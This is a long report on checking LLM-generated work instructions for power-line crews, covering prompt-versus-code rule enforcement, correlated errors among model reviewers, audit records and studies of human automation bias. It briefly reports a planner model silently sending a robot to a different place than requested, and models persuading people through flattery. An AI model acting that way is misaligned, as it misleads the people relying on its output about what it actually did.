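Developers often put rules in a model's prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with enforcing the rules in code, for instructions sent to robots rather than people. In the first experiment, a simulated drone searched for a victim and a rover drove to the spot. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, planned the steps in 20 scenarios, eight of which contained a fault such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position. A false dispatch was an invalid step that the system sent to a robot. The second experiment repeated the comparison with the control software for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, using stand-ins for the robots themselves. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

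| Setup | False dispatches, drone and rover | False dispatches, humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 53% [39–67] | 94% [81–98] |
| List of robot skills in the prompt | 23% [14–37] | 29% [17–46] |
| Skills and rules in the prompt | 23% [14–37] | 26% [14–42] |
| Same prompt, rules enforced in code | 0% [0–8] | 0% [0–10] |

Most of the improvement from the prompt came from the list of skills. Adding the rules made no difference for the first crew and little for the second. To rule out luck in the planning, Liu and colleagues also sent identical plans through both versions of the second system. False dispatches fell from 9 of 35 steps without enforcement to none with it.

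The model with the skills and rules in its prompt also made errors that were harder to see. One request was to have a cube carried to a rooftop helipad, which was not among the known places. The model without a skill list invented a skill, while the model with the skills and rules sent the robot to a different, known place. A check that accepts any known location would pass this, just as a check that accepts any existing switch would pass S-41. Liu and colleagues' code caught the error because it also required the destination to match the request.

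The code also checked each step again just before sending it, because the rover's destination didn't exist until the drone had found the victim and so couldn't be validated at the planning stage. A utility could likewise check each instruction against the plan's current version and the latest report on S-15 just before sending it, which would catch an instruction that had been correct an hour earlier but was now outdated.

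With so few steps, the true rate behind the zeros could be several percent. The code guarantees compliance only with the rules that somebody wrote, and it stops the job without finding another way to do it. A robot receives the exact command that the code approved, but a crew receives a sentence describing it. Approving the row "CLOSE, S-14, dispatcher's order only" therefore doesn't guarantee that the sentence is correct unless a template produced it.

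### A second language model as reviewer

A separate model can compare the text with the plan and list any differences. This is the most flexible check, able to detect a vague "the switch", a condition missing from unusually worded text or a sentence of unwanted advice. It may also flag a plan that both other models got wrong, if it has learned the general rule. The trained checker in Oksanen's study worked this way and found 91% of the planted errors, but only 62% of changed units, which simple code catches easily.

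A model used as a reviewer can both reject correct work and miss errors. In the tests by Amster and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone and without extra guidance, rejected 20% of the correct program specifications and missed a quarter of the cases in which the error was in the request. Gemini 3.7 Flash did much better on the same material, so a utility would have to test the model it means to use.

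The following table gives the likely strengths of each check, judged from how it works. The rule check here examines only the plan.

| Error | Template | Exact matching | Back-translation | Rule check | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier or number | Prevents | Catches | Catches | Misses | Usually catches |
| Missing step | Prevents | Catches | Catches, unless the model restores the step | Misses | Usually catches |
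| Changed order | Prevents | Catches | Catches, unless the model restores the order | Misses | Usually catches |
| Lost condition | Prevents | Often misses | Catches, unless the model restores the condition | Misses | Often catches |
| Unsupported addition | Prevents | Catches only new numbers or devices | Catches only with a column for it | Misses | Often catches |
| Vague reference | Prevents | Catches | Misses if the model guesses the device | Misses | Sometimes catches |
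| Outdated version | Misses | Catches if it compares version numbers at release | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Faithful wording of a wrong plan | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches if a rule and correct data cover it | Sometimes catches |

### Adding up the layers

Since each check misses something, the natural answer is to use several. Suppose 9.5% of instructions contain an error, as in the earlier illustration with 20 fields. Out of 1,000 instructions, 95 are faulty. Software that catches 90% of them leaves 9.5. If an approver then catches half of those, 4.75 remain, or about 5 per 1,000:

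remaining faults = 0.095 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.00475

The multiplication assumes that the approver finds the faults the software missed as easily as any others. That is doubtful, because the remaining faults are likely to be harder to find. For example, 80 of the 95 faults might be easy to find and 15 hard. If the software catches all the easy ones and an average of 5.5 hard ones, it still catches 90% overall. If the approver, working alone, would catch 46 easy ones and 1.5 hard ones, that is still half. But the software leaves only hard faults for the approver, who catches a tenth of them. About 8.6 faulty instructions per 1,000 then reach crews, almost twice as many as the multiplication gives, although neither layer performs worse on its own. If the approver missed everything the software missed, the figure would be 9.5.

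This problem is pronounced when language models review each other's work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose two reviewers each err 8% of the time. If they were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 4.9% of cases, and the second reviewer would correct about 4 in 10 of the first one's errors, compared with about 9 in 10 if they were independent.

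Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as a number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five open models, each run with two kinds of prompt, served as ten judges. Their ρ was 0.206, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

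Using a reviewer model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models in general. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from one provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and models built to choose among fixed answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, software has no contradiction to detect.

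A second layer of checking works better if it uses different information or a different method from the first. Code that matches numbers doesn't make errors in the same way as a language model, and a position signal from S-15 doesn't depend on the network model that the solver and the rule engine share. A utility can also measure how often the software and the approvers miss the same errors. It can plant known errors in test instructions, run the software, and give approvers only the instructions with errors the software missed. The calculation should use the approvers' success rate on those instructions.

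More layers also produce more false alarms. Oksanen's trained checker raised an alert on 3.4% of unaltered passages, and most of the alerts examined in Finnish were mistaken. If an instruction has six steps and each has a 3.4% chance of an alert, about 19% of correct instructions will get at least one. Among 1,000 instructions, the software would hold back roughly 170 correct ones, twice the number of faulty ones it catches. Experiments on people would have to test how well approvers cope with this.

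### What the record should contain

The checks also produce evidence that is worth keeping. For the S-14 job, a useful record would contain:

| Item | Example | What it can settle later |
|---|---|---|
| Plan version | Version 3, 04:10 | Whether the crew had the current plan |
| Source field for each statement | "Only when the dispatcher orders it": row 6, condition | Whether the error began in the plan or the wording |
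| Model and prompt version | Exact model release, prompt 12 | Which other instructions may have the same fault |
| Check results | Device numbers passed; generator rule had nothing to test | Whether a check failed, passed or never applied |
| Human edits | Dispatcher shortened step 2 at 04:21 | Whether a person introduced the error |
| Approver | Name, time opened, time released | Who released the text and how long they had it |
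| Text as delivered | Final wording in the crew's language | What the crew actually read |
| Crew's reply | "S-15 found closed", 05:02 | What the crew noticed, and when |

The record should include rejected drafts as well as the final one. Lecomte and Germain propose a log that pairs every proposal from the language model with the checker's verdict. If the model needed four attempts to word one job, the last may have passed by luck, and a log of only the accepted drafts would not show the three rejections before it.

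The software must also repeat its checks after a person edits the text. Otherwise, if a dispatcher shortens step 2, the stored results describe a text that the crew never received. The record should contain the exact text delivered to the crew, because running the model again may produce different wording.

Model and prompt versions matter because a supplier can replace a model while the utility's software stays the same. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out which tests a language model needs in the nuclear industry. It includes repeating qualification tests once a system is in use and checking whether its performance has drifted. Without version numbers, nobody could tell which instructions were written before a change.

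All this helps an investigator far more than a crew. An investigator knows that something went wrong and roughly where, and has weeks to compare the plan, the drafts and the check results, while the crew has only the text, a few minutes and no sign yet of trouble. If the record stays on a server, the crew can't see that the generator rule had no data to test, and may take the approved instruction as proof that somebody checked for generators. Even if the crew could open the record, few people would search a long log beside a damaged line at night. The software could print the unresolved result, "No generator data for this section," next to step 2. The crew would then have a reason to look for a generator before starting the repair.

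## Experiments on whether people notice wrong automated advice

A crew can have everything it needs to spot a wrong switch number and still open the wrong switch. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied such failures by giving people automated advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they notice the errors. No such experiment seems to have given line workers, maintenance technicians or emergency crews instructions from a language model. The participants have been pilots, doctors, cadets, students and, most often, people recruited online.

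In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI. They concluded that nobody had yet studied trust in language models under the particular risks of a nuclear plant. Their own experiments, which were still under way, compared university students with laboratory employees.

### Cockpits and a staged evacuation

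An early experiment used a basic flight simulator and 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found that the students who had only the flight instruments did better than those with the computer.

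*Automation*, a NASA-funded report on a flight task, gives accuracy across all events as 88.67% with an automated aid and 83.68% without one. But on the six events where the aid failed, people without it were right 97% of the time. Those events were easy for anyone watching the instruments, and the people with the aid had largely stopped watching. A utility that compared only the averages would see an improvement and miss the errors the aid introduced.

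Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern, computerised aircraft fly simulated flights with opportunities for both commission and omission errors. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. If line crews do the same, a worker's sincere statement that the plate read S-14 would be weak evidence that it did.

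In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted (a commission error), and just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not reported (an omission error). This result is relevant to line crews because they rarely work alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. For the S-14 job, such training might help a crew question "Open S-41" but do little to help them notice that a check of S-15 is missing.

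Urgency seems to make people more likely to follow an unreliable guide. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot first guided each of 26 participants through a building, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off artificial smoke and fire alarms, and all 26 followed the robot. In further trials, some people followed it even towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Computerworld (2016) reported that without the simulated emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

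The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several innocent explanations that the researchers offered. The participants may have known that they were in no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to finish the experiment. The robot put some of them off only when it made a mistake during the emergency itself. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024), by one of the researchers, reports further work in which people also tended to overtrust robots. Visitors in an unfamiliar building are a poor stand-in for a trained crew, though they have more in common with a crew brought in from another region after a storm.

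### Catching errors with the evidence on screen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automation bias with an experiment on 2,784 people, originally reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants were recruited online in the United States, and each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave one figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. They scored participants on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

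How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggestion | Caught | Nearest error in the S-14 job |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% | "Open S-41" |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A real switch from another row of the plan |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the tutorial | 31% | A step that breaks a safety rule |

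These participants were in the position of an approver rather than a crew, because they could see the correct figure. The researchers had also told them that the suggestion came from an AI, and they had only one question to answer. Even so, they missed nearly one in five confused digits. That is a good reason to have software compare switch numbers, since its accuracy doesn't drop with repetition.

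The low figure for broken rules probably transfers less well. The participants had learned the definitions from three screens of instructions a few minutes earlier, whereas a line worker has practised testing before grounding for years. An approver checking a rule that rarely comes up may be closer to the participants. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct suggestions. In one table, the suggested figure was right, but people needed to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly.

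People's general opinion of AI mattered more than their age, sex or ethnicity. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week before the experiment. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but rejected more correct suggestions. Starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones made no clear difference to how people handled the rest.

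#### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

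The analysis used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice by looking at the picture again. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are small partly because they include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at wrong AI advice, adjusting for differences between the groups, and estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

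The cadets had more training in both military decisions and AI, but the experiment can't show that this caused the gap between the groups. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give, and following advice is sensible for somebody who is guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys were done in different years, and people's experience of AI changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025.

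Both groups made the opposite error, rejecting correct AI advice, far more often. The public did so in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. A crew that made this error could skip a correct but unfamiliar step, such as closing a tie switch that is nearly always open. Training that makes people harder to mislead does not necessarily make them more willing to accept correct advice.

### Plans and documents

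Two experiments come closer to the text that a crew or an approver would read. In the first, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people recruited online to accept or reject plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. A solver's plans were always right. Half of the plans attributed to a language model, GPT-4o, were wrong. Each participant judged two plans in each of four conditions:

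| Source of the plan | Average correct judgements out of 2 | Trust before and after the intervention (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.76 | 5.68 → 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 → 3.85 |
| Language model, with explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from the model alone |
| Language model, with a chance to revise the plan | 1.38 | 4.12 → 4.45 |

The solver made no errors, so its higher score doesn't show that errors in its plans would be easier to spot. Anyone who accepted everything would have scored 2. In the last condition, people chose a line in the plan, and the same model rewrote the plan from there. Their trust rose slightly and their judgement got slightly worse, though neither difference was statistically significant. This would be worth testing with approvers, because a dispatcher who has asked for a new draft of an order may feel that somebody has checked it, even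 though the same model wrote both drafts.

Each participant made only eight judgements, so the study is too small to estimate rates reliably. Participants also had the puzzle's starting position, goal and rules, but a crew that received only "Open switch S-41" would have none of these.

In the second experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 computer engineering students at the University of Florence look for faults in two documents that described simple video games. Each document had about 40 requirements, and about half contained a planted weakness. Several of the weaknesses, including pronouns with no clear referent, contradictory numbers and sentences that don't make clear who acts, would be just as bad in a switching order. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it, a week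 earlier or later.

Students' detection scores were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, and using it did not save time. The uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Students who worked alone in the first session improved by about 12% in the second, while those who started with ChatGPT improved by about 7%. A utility that gives new approvers an AI reviewer from their first day might therefore slow the learning they need to overrule it.

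Broccia and colleagues did not control how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, and they let the students decide how much to use it, so the result could reflect misplaced trust, poor prompts or the distraction of working with two windows. The study used versions of ChatGPT from May 2025, and newer models would probably find more of the weaknesses. Better answers would improve the students' average performance, but the students would still have to recognise the remaining bad ones.

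### Effort, time and accountability

Noticing an error is of little use if nobody reports it, and reporting takes effort. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The first group rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Its overall accuracy did not suffer, because it also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A crew that has to fill in a form to query a step will presumably query fewer steps. On a power line, a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary question, so asking fewer unnecessary questions would not make up for missing more errors.

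Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors, after accounting for other differences, but also raised more false alarms. This supports giving crews time to check, although the result may only reflect that careful people work more slowly.

The clearest evidence on the effect of a time limit comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 trained pathologists and other pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. They worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases participants abandoned a correct first estimate to follow wrong advice. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the final estimates were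 further from the truth.

The researchers examined how far people moved towards the advice. A common measure for this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60% and the final estimate is 50%. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more when time was short.

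People can compromise on a percentage, and averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy, but a worker can't compromise between switches S-14 and S-41. The result applies more directly to quantities in an instruction, such as a torque value or the length of cable to bring. A worker who expects 3 newton-metres from experience but is given 25 in the instruction might settle on something in between and still break the bolt.

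In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This correlation may arise because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no consistent effect, but it was only 75 pence.

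People who worry about how they look to others can end up rejecting good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants did a visual task with recommendations from an AI that they knew was 85% accurate. When the researcher gave them reason to worry about their image, they followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. An experienced line worker may likewise not want colleagues to see him or her rely on a computer. Workers on another crew might instead be embarrassed to hold up the job with a question.

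### Rare errors and missing feedback

People do respond to errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the ten failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

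The bids fell much less than the tool's apparent value. When success pays 50 cents, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. This comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own descriptions and may have doubted their skill. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams also made no clear difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to be more alarming. If crews react in the same way, a garbled switch number may not make them more suspicious of the harder steps, even though a human dispatcher would be unlikely to make that error.

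The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not the ability to find its mistakes, and every participant saw which attempts had failed. The lowest error rate tested, 10%, is also far above what a utility would accept. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

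There is a statistical reason why rare errors are hard to act on, even for someone who remains alert. Let f be the share of instructions that are faulty, h the chance that a faulty one looks suspicious to the crew, and a the chance that a correct one does. Then

share of suspicions that are justified = (f × h) ÷ (f × h + (1 − f) × a)

Suppose h is 80% and a is 5%. If four in seven instructions are faulty, as in the scored part of the emissions experiment, about 96% of the crew's suspicions are justified. If only 5 in 1,000 are faulty, about 7% are justified. The crew would then suspect about 54 of every 1,000 instructions, and the dispatcher would find nothing wrong with 50 of them. The crew could easily learn from this to stop calling, even if it could still recognise bad instructions as well as before. Experiments with many errors therefore probably overstate how often crews would speak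 up.

Crews also learn less than they could from the errors they receive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people never find out whether advice was right. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

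When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted how much they relied on each assistant. Across the experiments, they relied on the helpful assistants 67% of the time and on the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, they did not adjust. An assistant that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

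Crews get some feedback from field work, such as when they drive to a switch that doesn't exist and learn that the instructions are wrong. But leaving out the check of S-15 usually does no harm, and the crew may then take the result as evidence that the instructions are reliable. The questions in the experiment were also chosen to be difficult for the students, who got about half of them right in a trial run, and crews know far more about switching. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage over false ones only among people who were already very confident in their answer.

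### Does expertise protect people?

Many of these results come from people with little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement in the field. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave unfamiliar work to people with relevant training. Three studied experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also had experts doing work that suited them.

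The subgroups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the counts are approximate. The experts' tasks may also have differed in other ways. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which are hard to check. Still, the pattern is encouraging for crews, who know their job and can be hurt if it goes wrong.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues were doing a familiar task, and they still gave up some correct estimates. Those with more experience tended to rely less on the AI, but they still relied on it to some extent. In a review that Rosbach and colleagues cite, the rate of such reversals was 6% to 11% in several medical fields. Another review found that wrong advice from decision software raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Mosier's pilots were also professionals.

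These findings are compatible if expertise mainly helps people recognise wrong advice when they look at the evidence, but doesn't ensure that they look. An expert who trusts the aid may skip the check, or may check and explain away the evidence. This matters most for omissions, where nothing in the advice prompts a check. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians used an AI that could withhold its prediction. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed a condition in more cases. Crews may face a similar risk with software that marks doubtful steps, if they assume that somebody has checked the unmarked ones.

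Visiting crews lack knowledge of the place, even when they are experts in the task. No experiment appears to have separated task expertise from local knowledge.

### When explanations help

According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. So the effect depends on whether the explanation leads the reader to evidence or replaces it.

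In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people recruited online each judged whether 20 claims were true, with 16 people in each of five conditions. Some had passages retrieved by a search, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, and the explanation was much faster to use, partly because reading it replaced the work of checking evidence. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers did significantly worse than people who had no help.

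In the puzzle experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy rose from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2 when participants saw explanations. The researchers had written these by hand, and they told participants, before they decided, whether the plan was correct and, if not, which step failed. The result shows that people do better when a reliable source tells them the answer, but a language model that could detect that its plan was wrong would not have to send it. The mathematics experiment by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence about explanations, because readers could compare each step with the problem on the screen.

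By this reasoning, a crew would gain more from a fact it can check at a glance, such as the location of the broken pole, than from a paragraph about why the switching order is safe.

An assistant that answers questions could be riskier still. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a hint that gave only the assistant's answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In one experiment, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The researchers had told the models to argue for a given answer, which a utility would not do. But a worker who rightly doubts S-41 and asks an app about it could still be convinced if the app's answer relied on the same wrong record.

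Showing people arguments for both sides can help, but only in some cases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people recruited online questions that were too hard for them, along with answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. Similarly, an approver who starts out believing an instruction might become more confident in it after an hour with the manuals, even if it is wrong.

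Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by contributing knowledge that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models' knowledge grows. Crews keep this advantage whenever they can see something on site that nobody has reported, but they are in a much weaker position when they can only judge the model's reasoning.

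People also use advice better if they commit to their own answer before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Ziadeh and Knoche report better decisions when users form a hypothesis before consulting the AI. Before reading the generated steps, a crew could mark on a diagram which switches it would open. Any difference would stand out, and the exercise would make the crew look for a second supply even if the text didn't mention one. This might reduce omission errors, which training failed to do in the cockpit experiments, but nobody appears to have tried it with generated work instructions.

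### How close the experiments come to a crew's job

The recent experiments differ from field work in different ways, so their detection rates can't simply be averaged or applied to crews:

| Study | What participants could check against | Main difference from a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | The original table, on the same screen | Over half of the scored suggestions were wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft's visible features | Seconds to decide, and no real consequences |
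| Chen and colleagues | The puzzle's rules and goal | A complete and simple world, with nothing hidden |
| Broccia and colleagues | The document and a guide to typical faults | Novices at a desk, who chose when to ask the AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The microscope image | A numerical estimate, with room for compromise |
| Anthis and colleagues | Nothing; they saw whether the tool had succeeded | A decision to use a tool, not to check its output |
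| Jones and colleagues | Their own knowledge | Students, on questions chosen to be difficult |

Some of these differences suggest that crews would do better than the participants. Crews have years of training, their own safety depends on whether the instructions are right, and a voltage tester gives them a check that is independent of the model. Other differences suggest that crews would do worse. They often lack the plan, see few faulty instructions, and may never learn that an instruction was faulty if following it caused no harm. The experiments don't show which differences matter more.

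A utility could test this at its own training yard with real crews, dead lines and a long run of generated instructions. Nearly all the instructions would be correct, but a few would contain the S-41 error or omit the check of S-15. Giving half of the crews the plan's rows and a diagram would show how much these help them catch errors. The test would be slow, because at a realistic error rate there would be no error to catch on most days. Planting more errors would speed it up, but the crews would soon start looking for them.

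## Workplace evidence on following and overriding automated instructions

Employers can study how people respond to automated instructions without planting errors, because their staff already work from such instructions. Several companies and one government agency have run experiments on their own staff during real work. The software in these studies chose boxes, drinks or legal cases, and none of it needed a language model. No study covered line crews. The closest participants were warehouse packers, who handle physical objects and can see things the software can't detect.

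The studies are easy to misread because they measure different things. Compliance is whether a worker followed the instruction, productivity is how much work was finished in a given time, and correctness is whether the instruction was right. Company systems routinely record compliance and productivity, but establishing correctness takes an investigation, and these studies mostly measured it indirectly or not at all.

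### Packers who chose a bigger box

In the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, software assigns items to boxes and sets the packing order to minimize wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. On the whole, the departures slowed packing.

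Sun and colleagues give two explanations. In what they call information deviations, the packer knows something that the software doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a lamp has a handle that the recorded measurements leave out. In complexity deviations, the instruction may be good, but the packer is unwilling or unable to follow it exactly. Miller (2020) writes in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that this can happen when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones. Fitting them all into a tight box is difficult, and using a bigger box is easier.

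Line crews could depart from a plan because they have information the planner lacks or because a correct instruction is hard to carry out. For example, a crew might refuse to operate switch S-14 because its pole is leaning, or skip the check of switch S-15 because it is a long walk away in the dark. A log might show both as a step not done.

Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages a packer would probably move to a larger box. A new algorithm adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance, typically by choosing a larger box itself. In a two-week test in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, they randomly assigned each order to the new or old algorithm. Among the packages the model flagged, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller reports that the company might spend more on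 boxes but could save over $2.6 million a year overall.

The experiment is strong evidence about compliance and productivity because it was large and random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. Its only measure of correctness is packing speed. Compliance rose because the software had moved closer to what packers already did, not because they became more obedient or better at judging instructions.

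This solution is sensible for boxes, where the worst result is some wasted cardboard, but it could be dangerous in switching work. If crews often skipped the check of S-15, software trained to anticipate this might drop the step from the plan. Compliance would then look excellent, but the job would be less safe. A utility could still learn from departures, but it would first have to find out whether crews had better information or the instruction was awkward. It could correct its records if the crews had better information. If the check of S-15 was awkward, it might install a remote position signal there so that nobody has to walk to it.

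### Good advice that workers ignored

Software can also fail because following it is too much trouble. For *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) worked with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then used the week's sales to improve its next choice. According to HKUST (2023), Kawaguchi's university in Hong Kong, the algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because on average the workers didn't follow it.

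Although the workers had a financial reason to increase sales, HKUST (2022) reports that they ignored the advice, mainly because it gave them more work, and that the best performers were more likely to ignore it. When the company asked workers to predict the sales of new products and built their predictions into the algorithm's starting estimates, some began to follow it. High performers were now more likely than others to follow it, but the overall effect was small.

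People may follow advice more readily if they helped shape it. But the predictions also changed the advice, so it may have come closer to what the workers would have done without it. Similarly, if a utility asked crews for their view of a job before running the solver and the crews then objected less, the plans might have improved or just become more familiar.

Workers also chose where to follow the algorithm's suggestions, and they avoided doing so on the busiest machines. The machines where they followed the advice were therefore not a representative sample, and sales from those machines would be a poor guide to what full compliance would achieve. Crews might likewise follow generated instructions on routine jobs and rely on their own judgement on difficult ones. A high overall compliance rate would then be weak evidence about the jobs that matter most.

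Kawaguchi measured compliance and its effect on sales. The simulations suggest that the advice was good on average, so many refusals probably cost the company money. But the study did not establish whether each recommendation was right, so it doesn't show that a particular worker was wrong to refuse one.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a study of shops, found that managers kept postponing stock orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. The paper attributes this to behavioural biases. Biases could well produce this pattern, but so could knowledge of a local festival or a late lorry. The timing of an override isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

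### The same task from a person or a machine

Workers may respond to where an instruction seems to come from, even when its content is the same. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested this for 15 days in another Alibaba warehouse, where workers follow pick lists to collect products from shelves. Half of the workers received their lists from a person, and the other half from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm to divide the work. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

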